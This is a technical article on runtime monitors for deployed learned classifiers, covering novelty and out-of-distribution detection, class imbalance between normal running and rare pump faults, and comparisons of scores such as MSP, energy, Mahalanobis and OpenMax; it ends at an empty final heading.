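# Runtime monitoring of deployed learned systems for novel inputs and rare faults

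## What a runtime monitor has to tell apart

A runtime monitor watches a system in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Older monitors check rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as that the pressure must stay below a limit or that two sensors must agree. Many newer monitors are learned, meaning that engineers fit a statistical model to recorded data and the model scores each new reading by how similar it is to that data. This works for signals too complicated for hand-written rules, such as vibration, camera images or text, but no recording includes everything that can happen.

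Nearly all the data that reaches a monitor comes from ordinary operation. A little comes from known faults that engineers have seldom recorded, and occasionally some is of a kind nobody has recorded before. Ordinary operation needs no response, a known fault needs its known repair, and anything new needs a person to find out what it is. If a monitor confuses these cases, people do the wrong work or fail to respond when they should.

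### A pump, and two kinds of monitored system

For example, a water pump might have a vibration sensor on its casing. Software cuts the signal into short windows and passes each one to a learned classifier, a function that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. Of every 1,000 windows, 999 show normal running, the common class, which is a known condition with many training examples. The remaining window shows a failing bearing, a rare known fault that has a name and a repair procedure but perhaps thirty training examples. Occasionally, at an unknown rate, the pump develops a fault of a kind absent from the training data, such as an imbalance in the rotating parts, which is a novel case.

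Such unequal numbers are called class imbalance, and a dataset in which many classes have few examples is called "long-tailed". The imbalance makes plain accuracy nearly worthless, because a classifier that labeled every window "normal" would be right about 99.9% of the time without ever finding a fault.

In this plant the monitored system is a machine, and the learned classifier is part of the monitor. In the other arrangement, the monitored system is itself a learned model, and the monitor watches its inputs, internal values and outputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing, and monitors that reject images on which the network is likely to fail. These monitors also learn from data, because safety engineers cannot interpret a condition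 on the value of one neuron and so cannot simply write rules for the network.

The same software can be both a monitor and a monitored system. The pump classifier monitors the pump, and a second monitor can in turn watch the classifier. The problem to detect depends on what is being monitored. For the pump, it is a physical fault. For the runway network, it is a wrong output, and Dario and colleagues stress that a network can fail on a familiar image (one kind of "out-of-model-scope" input) and succeed on an unfamiliar one.

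### From vibration to an alarm

*One-class classification* (Tax, 2001), a doctoral thesis from Delft, used data from a real submersible water pump on a test bed. Software turned each stretch of vibration into a power spectrum, which records how strongly the pump shakes at each frequency, and reduced the spectrum to 64 numbers or fewer. Numbers that describe an input are called its features. An input with 64 features is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and learning from examples relies on the assumption that nearby points represent similar conditions.

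From the features a typical neural classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and users commonly read these as probabilities. For logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the pump classifier gives "normal" a logit of 4 and "bearing failure" a logit of 0. Softmax then assigns "normal" a probability of about 98%. Logits of −6 and −10 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". An input that fits neither class can therefore be classified as normal with high confidence.

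So the monitor also needs a novelty score s(x), which is higher when the input x looks less like the training data. The monitor reports x as novel if s(x) is greater than a threshold τ.

- The detection rate is the share of novel cases that the monitor reports as novel.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-novel cases that it reports as novel.

A lower threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Engineers can measure the false alarm rate from the recordings they already have of the healthy pump, but measuring the detection rate requires examples of faults that nobody has recorded. To work without such examples, Tax assumed that unknown faults are spread evenly around the healthy data. Under that assumption, the best detector accepts the healthy windows while enclosing as little space as possible. He concedes that nobody can check the assumption without example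 faults.

A monitor can have a low overall false alarm rate and still be wrong every time about a rare fault it has examples of. In 100,000 windows, the pump produces 99,900 normal ones and 100 with the failing bearing, the only fault the monitor has examples of. If the monitor reports all 100 bearing windows as new, the overall false alarm rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

On the Delft test bed, the trade-off depended heavily on the sensors. Tax compared four detectors, each trained only on healthy windows. With five sensors and the data reduced to five features, limiting rejections of healthy windows to 5% meant accepting 50 to 60% of the faulty ones. After he dropped the two noisiest sensors and kept all 64 features, a detector could accept every healthy window and still reject more than 80% of the faulty ones. The test set held 666 faulty windows and 234 healthy ones,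 a far higher share of faults than one in a thousand, so these results make a monitor look better than it would in the field. The experiment also left out the harder half of a monitor's task. It treated all the faults (a loose foundation, an imbalance, a bearing failure) as one group of outliers, so it measured only how well a detector separates a healthy pump from an unhealthy one. On the example pump, such a detector could not tell the known bearing failure from a fault nobody has seen.

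### Anomaly, novelty, drift: words that authors use differently

The terminology is inconsistent, and the disagreements change what a monitor is supposed to report. *Anomaly* is the broadest term and covers any departure from normal behaviour. The failing bearing and the unlabelled imbalance are both anomalies, so a pump operator needs more specific terms to tell them apart.

The term *novelty* is used even less consistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) takes horses as the normal class. A zebra is then an anomaly, an improbable horse is an outlier, and a new breed of horse is a novelty, which still counts as normal because the normal class has grown into a new region. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) instead groups novelty detection with the detection of semantic anomalies, inputs whose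 meaning has changed, so the zebra is the novelty. Tax lists outlier detection, novelty detection and concept learning as different names for a single problem. The names for errors also conflict. In his tables, a "false positive" is a fault that the detector accepts as healthy, whereas control-room operators would use the term for a false alarm.

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) describes data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and remark that the subtle differences between it and its neighbours often confuse readers and practitioners. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a formal version. Write X for the inputs and Y for the labels. Data are OOD when the joint distribution P(X, Y) in use differs from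 the one in training, and this can happen in two ways:

- Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The pump runs at a new speed, the vibration looks different, and a healthy pump is still healthy.
- Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes, typically because a new class has appeared. Their example is a classifier of dogs and cats that meets a fox.

Taken literally, the definition compares whole distributions, but a monitor must judge one window at a time. If bearing failures rose from one window in 1,000 to one in 100, the joint distribution would change and the data would be OOD, even though every window would be of a known kind. Dario and colleagues find that people use "OOD" loosely, so they restrict it to inputs that are outside the training distribution but within the conditions the system was designed for.

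Covariate shift is a major complication in monitoring machines, because an input can be new to the monitor even when nothing is wrong with the machine. When Tax trained his detectors on healthy windows from a single pump speed and tested them on all five speeds, all the detectors did poorly.

*Open-set recognition* names a task, while the other terms name kinds of input. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) defines it as classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting those from unknown ones. An ordinary classifier works on a closed set, where every input is assumed to belong to a listed class. An anomaly detector separates known from unknown but cannot identify which known class an input belongs to. The pump needs both abilities, so its task is open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats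 novelty detection, or one-class classification, as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with only one known class.

*Gradual drift*, finally, is a slow change in the data over time, as when seals wear, the water warms up in summer, or the sensor's mounting loosens. No single window is of a new kind, but after a year all of them are a little further from the training data. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that forecast electricity demand from past usage and weather, which fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Drift tends to raise the novelty scores of ordinary windows until the false alarm rate climbs, whereas a novel fault usually produces a few windows far from the rest. However, a fault that grows slowly can look like drift, and no definition clearly separates the two in that case.

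### Four ways to confuse the cases

A monitor that labels a normal window as new raises a false alarm. Because 999 of every 1,000 windows are normal, this will be the most frequent error at almost any setting. Each of the confusions below involves a real fault.

| Confusion | On the pump | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rare known fault reported as new | The bearing fails and the monitor announces an unknown condition | Specialists investigate a fault that already has a repair procedure; the repair waits, and operators learn to discount the "new" alarm |
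| Novel case filed under a common class | The imbalance appears and the monitor reports normal running | No alarm, no repair and no record; the pump runs on until the damage shows by other means |
| Novel case filed under a rare known fault | The imbalance appears and the monitor reports a bearing failure | A crew replaces a sound bearing and the fault persists; the mislabelled windows may enter a very small training set |
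| Rare known fault filed under a common class | The bearing fails and the monitor reports normal running | A fault with a known remedy goes untreated and worsens |

The second and third rows are both forms of absorption, the error of assigning a novel case to a known class. The third at least raises an alarm, so someone opens the pump, finds nothing wrong with the bearing and has a chance to notice the mistake. The mistake can still do lasting harm, because if there are thirty genuine examples of bearing failure on file, ten mislabelled windows would make up a quarter of the class.

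A missed bearing failure also raises no alarm, and on a given day it may do more harm than a missed novelty. But engineers can test for missed bearing failures beforehand, which they can't do for novelties. They hold back some of their thirty examples, run them through the monitor and count how many it labels normal. With so few examples, this gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

No such test set exists for novel cases that the monitor classifies as normal, and these errors leave little trace. Operators don't examine a pump that the monitor marks as healthy, so nobody corrects the label, and the data windows are archived as normal running. The recorded accuracy therefore doesn't change. If the team later retrains on the archive, the training examples of normal running will include the new fault.

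Many novel inputs produce low confidence, and a rule that rejects uncertain answers will catch those, but the rule was built for another purpose. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that classifiers with a reject option refuse inputs that are ambiguous between known classes, such as a window halfway between normal and bearing failure. A novel input may be far from the boundary between those classes. In a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a flat boundary, confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so an unknown input far out on one side gets that side's label with high confidence. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, summarizes this as "uncertain is not unknown". Tax gives the example of a classifier that separates apples from pears without error until an odd apple appears in a far corner of the feature space, and the classifier labels it a pear.

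### Where the methods came from

The problem arose in fault diagnosis well before computer vision gave it its current name. In the early 1990s, Smyth and Mellstrom's *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* described a classifier that could reject classes absent from its training data. They reported that it identified novel classes on a NASA diagnosis task where conventional classifiers failed. In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth proposed running one model to estimate how probable a reading is at all and another to decide which known class it fits best. Work on monitoring learned models themselves is nearly as old. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* linked the reliability of a network's outputs to the novelty of its inputs, and tested this on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

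One-class classification went further and did without fault examples, because healthy recordings cost almost nothing, whereas a full set of fault recordings would, as Tax observes, require destroying the machine in every possible way. This is true of helicopter gearboxes, electric motors and nuclear plants. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained a system named Hippo to reconstruct examples of one class and treated inputs it reconstructed badly as outside that class. Tax, Ypma and Duin (1999), in *Pump failure detection using support vector data descriptions*, instead drew a closed boundary around the healthy data. Tax credits the name "one-class classification" to Moya and colleagues in 1993, though Minter had written of "single-class classification" in 1975.

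Open-set recognition got its formal definition from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Open Set Recognition*, who objected that almost all evaluations in computer vision tested systems only on classes known at training time. Their central quantity is open space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns x to a known class and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space far from any training example, and let S be a region that takes in both O and the training examples of that class. Then

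R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

If the pump classifier labels a vast region with no recorded windows as "normal", this ratio is close to one. Training minimises R_O(f) + λR_ε(f), where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ is its weight. Their first method, the 1-vs-set machine, added a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that a known class occupied a slab instead of half the space. Mahdavi and Carvalho note that some open space risk remained because the slab is still unbounded.

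## Choosing what the monitor measures

Most novelty scores in use are post-hoc, meaning engineers add them to an existing classifier without retraining it or using examples of novel cases.

What a monitor can measure depends on which data it can read. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) sort external monitors by whether they analyse a model's input, its internal representation or its output. A plant that buys a sealed pump classifier may get only the output, while one that trained its own can read all three, including the activation patterns of single neurons that some monitors use.

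### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest scores use only the logits or the softmax probabilities. Research papers usually define them as confidence scores, which are high for familiar inputs, so a minus sign turns each one into a novelty score:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): s(x) = −max_k p_k
- Maximum logit: s(x) = −max_k z_k
- Energy: s(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score contains the log-sum-exp of the logits z_k, which is a smoothed maximum. *MM++* (2026), which proposes a distance score and compares it with older scores, writes the log-sum-exp with an adjustable temperature T, as T log Σ exp(z_k/T). Setting T to 1 gives the formula in the list, and as T approaches zero, the expression approaches the maximum logit.

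Suppose a version of the pump classifier has three classes (normal, bearing failure and blocked inlet) and processes two windows:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (1, −2, −3) | 0.936 | 1 | 1.07 |

Every logit is 3 lower for the second window, so the evidence for all three classes is weaker. MSP still gives both windows the same novelty score, while the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp both fall by 3. If a sealed classifier returns only probabilities, no later calculation can recover this difference.

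The scores also treat runner-up classes differently. Strong runners-up raise the log-sum-exp, and they lower MSP because its logarithm equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) identifies this difference in sign as the main contrast between the two scores. If the second logit in (4, 1, 0) rises to 3, MSP drops from 0.94 to 0.72 while the log-sum-exp rises from 4.07 to 4.33. A window halfway between normal running and a bearing failure therefore looks more novel by MSP and slightly less novel by energy.

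Real networks seldom lower all their logits by exactly the same amount. More often the logits shrink towards zero together, which reduces MSP, but only slightly when the gaps between them are large. With two classes, gaps of 20 and 10 both give a top probability above 0.9999. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, plotted the features of networks trained on everyday objects and on birds, and found larger magnitudes for images of known classes than for unfamiliar ones. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, the idea that networks respond more to the absence of familiar features than to the presence of new ones. Training doesn't guarantee larger magnitudes for known classes, though, because the usual loss depends only on differences between logits and doesn't directly fix what a maximum logit of 4 should mean.

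Class imbalance pushes down the logits of rare classes. A classifier fitted to the pump data learns both how well a window matches each class and how common each class is. With two classes and 999 normal windows for every bearing failure, the difference in frequency alone lowers the bearing logit by log 999, or about 6.9, relative to the normal logit. A window that matches bearing failure 999 times better than normal running therefore gets two equal logits and an MSP of 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes. An MSP monitor would give this fairly clear bearing failure its highest novelty score. Maximum logit and energy have a similar weakness, since the largest logit of a bearing window tends to be smaller than that of an equally typical normal window. Engineers can remove the offset by weighting each class in training by the inverse of its frequency, but the network still has only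 thirty windows to learn from.

### Distances and densities

The penultimate layer, just before the logits, produces a vector of learned features h(x). A monitor with access to these features can measure how far an input is from the training data instead of relying on the classifier's output.

The Mahalanobis score measures the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

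Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ contains how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, so the same deviation counts for less in a noisier feature. Engineers need labelled training data to estimate the means and Σ, which takes one pass through the data.

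All classes share one covariance matrix, Σ, because thirty bearing-failure windows are too few to estimate a separate one. The penultimate layer of ResNet18, a small image network, has 512 features, so their covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. But when classes share a matrix, the most common class almost entirely determines it. Suppose normal windows have a standard deviation of 1 on some feature and bearing failures have a standard deviation of 3. With 999 normal windows for every bearing-failure window, the shared standard deviation is 1.004. If both classes follow bell curves and lie far apart, a monitor that flags windows more than three shared standard deviations from the nearest class mean will flag 0.3% of normal windows and 32% of bearing failures as new.

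Researchers have modified the score in several ways. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single background distribution fitted to all the data, and a version by Müller and Hein that first scales every feature vector to length one. The relative version was meant to help with novel inputs that resemble known ones, but it could miss faults in the pump. Since 99.9% of the windows are normal, the background distribution is nearly the same as the distribution of the normal class. For a fault that departs from normal in a new direction, the two distances are almost equal, so their difference is near zero, as it is for a healthy window.

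The nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption that each class forms one cloud around a mean. It is the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = ‖h(x) − h_(k)(x)‖.

This score needs no labels, but the monitor must store the features of every training example and search them for each input. Class imbalance affects the score through the choice of k. If the bearing class has only thirty windows and k = 50, at least twenty of the fifty neighbours will be normal windows, so the score of a failing bearing largely measures how different it is from a healthy pump. A smaller k avoids this but makes the score more sensitive to single bad examples. With k = 1, one mislabelled window is enough to make everything around it look familiar.

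Both distances become less reliable as the number of features grows. According to *CORE* (2026), the Mahalanobis score degrades when the covariance matrix collapses, and the nearest-neighbour score degrades because of hubness, in which a few training points become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate share of inputs and make novel ones look close to known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) instead searches for neighbours among the logit vectors, which have only one number per class and so also take less storage.

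Density estimation measures how probable an input is under a model of the training data, as Smyth did in the 1990s, with the score s(x) = −log p̂(x). The model might be a kernel estimate, which sums small bumps placed on every training example, or a neural network trained for the purpose. Engineers can fit it to the raw signal without access to the classifier. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still names two likelihood-based methods, though the recent benchmarks of post-hoc scores concentrate on logits and features.

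Class imbalance directly lowers the density assigned to rare classes. The overall density is a sum over classes, p(x) = Σ_c π_c p_c(x), where π_c is the share of training examples in class c. If bearing failures make up one window in 1,000, their part of the density shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and their novelty score rises by log 1,000, or 6.9. A typical bearing failure can then look as improbable as a very strange normal window. Equal class weights would remove this penalty, but they require labels and a separate density for bearing failures, which would have to be estimated from only thirty windows.

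| Score | Access to the classifier | Preparation, apart from the threshold | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output probabilities | None | One comparison per class |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | None | One comparison or exponential per class |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class means and a covariance matrix, from labelled data | One matrix calculation per class |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | Stored features of all training examples | A search through the store |
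| Density estimate | None, if fitted to the raw signal | A second model of the training data | From one formula to a full run of another network |

In a wheat-sorting task with 12 classes, about 83,000 training images and 512 features per image, a simple Mahalanobis calculation takes about 3 million multiplications. An exhaustive neighbour search takes about 43 million and requires 170 megabytes of stored features. A server can handle either easily, but storage may rule out the neighbour search on a small processor attached to the pump.

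### OpenMax and the fit to extremes

All these scores leave the classifier's list of classes unchanged. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced the softmax function with one that has an extra output for "unknown". They called it OpenMax. Engineers first prepare it from the training data:

1. Run the training examples through the network and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each class j, average their logit vectors to get a mean μ_j.
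2. Measure the distance from each kept example to its class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest in each class.

The fitted curve is F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j), where τ shifts the curve, λ sets its scale and κ its shape. It estimates the probability that an input at distance d from the mean is an outlier for class j. For each new input, OpenMax then does the following:

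1. Rank the classes by logit and take the top α of them (Bendale and Boult used ten).
2. Reduce the logit of the class at rank i by the fraction ((α − i)/α) × F(d), so that the leading class can lose the most.
3. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the logit of "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Report the input as unknown if that class wins, or if the largest probability is below a threshold ε.

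The printed algorithm has the exponential term where the accompanying text describes F. That version would reduce the logits of typical inputs instead of distant ones, so the steps here follow the text.

Suppose α is 3 and the window with logits (4, 1, 0) is far enough from the first two class means that F is 0.9 for both. The first logit falls by 60% to 1.6, the second falls by 30% to 0.7, and the third stays at 0. The logit for "unknown" is the total amount removed, 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7. After softmax, the probability of "unknown" is 65%, and that of "normal" has dropped from 94% to 22%.

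With the weaker logits (1, −2, −3) and the same values of F, the transfers cancel, so "unknown" gets a logit of 0 and a probability of 36%. "Normal" still leads with 54%, so only the threshold ε could reject the window. Bendale and Boult kept that threshold because they had seen novel images that had low overall activation but were too close to a class mean to be rejected by distance.

A test of OpenMax on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 artificial images built to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or about 4.3% of the total. It still failed to reject novel classes that were close variants of known ones.

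The Weibull fit relies on extreme value theory. As Mahdavi and Carvalho explain, if the largest of many independent values settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, including the Weibull. Engineers can therefore model the edge of a class without knowing how the rest of the class is distributed. But the theorem needs many values. The ImageNet classes had about 1,000 to 1,300 training images each, so the 20 largest distances were roughly the outermost 2%.

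A class with ten examples cannot supply 20 distances, and a fit to all ten describes the whole class rather than its edge. If the network misclassifies three of the ten, only seven distances remain to fit a curve with three parameters. Even in the easiest case, with the shape fixed at κ = 1 and only the scale λ to estimate, the standard error is about 22% of λ with 20 distances and 58% with three.

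The largest recorded distance is also a poor guide to the next one. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the n earlier ones, the chance that its distance exceeds all of theirs is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 distances is equally likely to be the largest. Conformal p-values use the same ranking argument. The chance is one in 1,001 for a class with 1,000 examples and one in 11 for a class with ten. With ten examples the true chance is higher, because the mean was calculated from those examples and they therefore lie closer to it than new ones will. On any one feature, new examples are typically about 11% further away.

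If the curve rises too early, the monitor reports genuine bearing failures as new. One odd or mislabelled window among the ten can stretch the curve so that novel faults pass as bearing failures. Using the 20 largest distances for every class adds a further distortion when class sizes differ, because 20 windows are only 0.02% of 99,900 normal windows but two-thirds of thirty bearing failures. This makes the boundary too tight around the rare fault and so loose around the normal class that novel inputs are more likely to be accepted as normal.

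### How the scores compare now

*VOLTA* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that MSP performed poorly on large-scale problems and that the maximum logit consistently beat it. By 2024 the advantage looked small. Wang and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. On large image collections, MSP averaged 78.1%, the maximum logit 79.3% and energy 79.4%.

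In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran the recent comparison closest to conditions in an industrial plant. They photographed grains, nuts, glass, stones and other small objects falling through a prototype sorting machine, collected 3.1 million images in 444 classes, and tested 22 post-hoc scores. The results below are averages over four sorting tasks, two kinds of network and four groups of novel inputs, from other foods to corrupted images.

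| Score | Novel inputs missed at a 5% false alarm rate | Missed at a 1% false alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 14% | 23% | 95.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 29% | 49% | 91.8% |
| OpenMax | 32% | 71% | 91.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 32% | 49% | 88.0% |
| Energy | 54% | 71% | 75.2% |
| Maximum logit | 54% | 72% | 75.5% |
| MSP | 62% | 81% | 81.1% |

GRAM ranks first, followed by the distance scores and then the output scores. GRAM checks correlations between activations in several layers of the network, so it needs the deepest access of any score in the table. OpenMax deteriorates more than any of the other 21 scores when the permitted false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. MSP has a better AUROC than energy or maximum logit but misses more novel inputs at both false alarm rates. The rankings differ because AUROC also counts thresholds that no plant would use.

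Even GRAM made errors a person would not. In the almond-sorting task, at a 5% false alarm rate, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts as almond products. The test conditions were also more favourable than most plants can offer. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the adjustable scores, including the k of the nearest-neighbour score, on a validation set that contained novel objects. They weighted classes by inverse frequency in training, and even the task with the fewest images per class averaged 900. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well any score works for a fault with thirty examples.

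The ranking also does not carry over to other data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the same team (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 scores to 56 networks of the same design, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. SCALE, which reshapes activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, although it had missed 53% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate on the sorting machine. GRAM stayed near the top. The combination of score and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either alone.

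A routine change in training can reverse the ranking of two novelty scores. When Wang and colleagues trained a small network with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, the average AUROC on one set of tests fell from 94.5% to 83.5% for energy, but only from 93.4% to 87.8% for MSP. A plant that retrains its classifier should therefore test its novelty score again, even if the classifier has become more accurate.

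Using a larger network doesn't reliably help either. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* reports that the Mahalanobis score separated two similar image collections better as the pretrained network grew. On the sorting machine, however, larger networks gave no clear advantage.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, MSP separated novel inputs from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known ones with only 67.7%. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell much less, from 89.1% to 84.0%, and GRAM's stayed at 89.7%. This is the paper's most relevant result for rare faults, because a classifier is likely to make many of its mistakes on classes with few examples. MSP is therefore probably the score that would most often flag a rare known fault as new.

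The same property is an advantage when the monitor's task is to catch a learned model's wrong outputs, as with the runway network. *VOLTA* notes that many scores that beat MSP at finding novel inputs are worse at finding misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well scores separate correct from incorrect classifications of known images, and measured an AUROC of 84.8% for MSP, 63.2% for the nearest-neighbour score and 50.0% for GRAM, which is no better than guessing.

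## Keeping rare known faults from being reported as new

Suppose the pump monitor uses a single vibration feature, and normal windows and bearing failures both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of the same width σ, with centres far apart. As before, 999 windows in 1,000 are normal and one shows the failing bearing. The overall density of the data is then

p(x) = 0.999 · N(x; μ_normal, σ) + 0.001 · N(x; μ_bearing, σ).

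Near either centre the other class adds almost nothing. The peak of a bell curve is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the density at the centre of the bearing class is 0.001/(σ√(2π)). At z standard deviations from the centre of the normal class, the density is 0.999 · exp(−z²/2)/(σ√(2π)). The two are equal when

exp(−z²/2) = 0.001/0.999, so z = √(2 ln 999) ≈ 3.72.

If engineers set the threshold at the density found 3.72 standard deviations from the centre of the normal class, the monitor reports only about one normal window in 5,000 as new. It also reports every bearing failure as new, because no bearing window has a higher density than the centre of its own class. In 100,000 windows, it raises about 20 "new" alarms for normal running and 100 for the failing bearing, so five out of six alarms are for a known fault.

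Any threshold that allows more false alarms has the same result. A stricter threshold, set at one false alarm per 100,000 normal windows, reduces the share of bearing failures reported as new to 1.7%, but the monitor then also accepts novel windows that lie closer to normal running. Adding features also reduces the share. With ten independent features and one false alarm per 5,000 normal windows, the monitor reports about 3% of bearing failures as new, which is still about 150 times the rate for normal windows. The share is lower because ordinary scatter in ten dimensions covers a wide range of densities, which lowers the threshold.

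### Scoring each class separately

The monitor can avoid this by ignoring the class shares. It then measures how far a window is from each class, in that class's own standard deviations, and reports the window as new only if it is far from all of them. With a cutoff of 3.72 around both centres, bearing failures and normal windows have the same false alarm rate. But the monitor also accepts a wider range of windows as bearing failures, so it will label some novel faults as bearing failures.

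This calculation assumes that engineers know the centre and width of the bearing class. They have to estimate both, and with few examples the estimated width is often too small. For n examples, the distance of a new window from the estimated centre, in estimated standard deviations, follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, stretched by √(1 + 1/n). A cutoff meant to give one false alarm in 5,000 then gives:

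| Training examples of the fault | Share of new examples reported as new |
|---|---|
| Very many | 1 in 5,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 160 |
| 5 | 1 in 36 |

Adding features makes the problem worse because the monitor also needs the covariances between them. With ten features and thirty examples, a monitor using the same cutoff reports about 6% of bearing failures as new, nearly 300 times the intended rate. With the 64 features of the Delft test bed, thirty windows vary in at most 29 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and engineers cannot compute the distance. They can use the covariance matrix of the normal class instead, as the standard Mahalanobis score in effect does, but this fails if the rare fault has a wider spread.

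### The share of new cases

In principle, Bayes' rule settles whether a window is known or new. Let ν be the share of incoming windows that are novel, let q(x) be the density of those novel windows, and let π_c and p_c(x) be the share and density of known class c. Then

P(new | x) = ν q(x) / [ν q(x) + (1 − ν) Σ_c π_c p_c(x)].

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the monitor should report a window as new when this probability exceeds one half. Engineers can estimate the known part from recordings, but not ν or q(x).

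The choice of ν can decide whether a window is reported as new. Tax assumed that unknown faults are spread evenly. If they are spread over a range of 100 standard deviations in the one-feature pump example, a window at the centre of the bearing class has a 2.4% probability of being new when ν is 0.1%, 20% when ν is 1%, and 57% when ν is 5%. The probability reaches 50% when ν is about 3.8%. A density threshold that reports every bearing failure as new is therefore correct only if novel windows are about forty times as common as bearing failures, or if they are equally common and missing a novel window is about forty times as bad as a mistaken report.

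No plant has a record from which to estimate ν, because the training data contain no novel cases by definition and later logs contain only the ones that somebody noticed. Scoring each class separately doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to treating all known classes as equally frequent and using a cutoff in place of ν and q(x). Those choices can sensibly reflect how serious each kind of error is, but they don't estimate how often known or novel cases occur.

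### Outlier exposure on imbalanced data

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2019, replaces the unknown q(x) with a collection of examples that belong to no known class. Engineers train the network to classify known examples correctly and to spread its probabilities evenly on outliers. For K classes the loss is

L = E_known[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)].

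The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. After training, MSP serves as the novelty score.

Most tests of this method under class imbalance use three image datasets that researchers made imbalanced by removing photographs. CIFAR10-LT has ten classes of everyday objects, ranging from 5,000 images of airplanes to 50 of trucks. CIFAR100-LT has 100 classes with 500 to 5 images each, and ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with 1,280 to 5 images each. For the two CIFAR datasets, the training outliers come from TinyImages, a large set of small photographs, and the novel test images come from six other datasets, which include textures, house numbers and scenes. The test sets have the same number of images for each known class.

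Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of novel images. With outlier exposure, it was 14.6% for a network trained on the balanced CIFAR10 and 34.8% for one trained on CIFAR10-LT, its long-tailed version. Part of this gap comes from the size of the training set rather than imbalance, since CIFAR10-LT has about 12,400 training images and CIFAR10 has 50,000. But when they plotted the network's features, outliers overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships, while the common classes of airplanes, automobiles and birds were separate from the outliers.

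They attribute this to the network's low confidence on classes with few training examples, since outlier exposure also teaches low confidence on outliers. Outliers also far outnumber rare-class images in training. In one later experiment, each training step used 256 outliers and 128 known images, so the network processed about 500 outliers for every truck image.

Standard corrections for class imbalance did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three of them: weighting rare classes more heavily in the loss, rescaling the final layer, and adjusting logits for class frequency. The false alarm rates on CIFAR10-LT were 37.1%, 33.8% and 34.9%, compared with 34.8% without correction.

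### Pushing rare classes away from outliers

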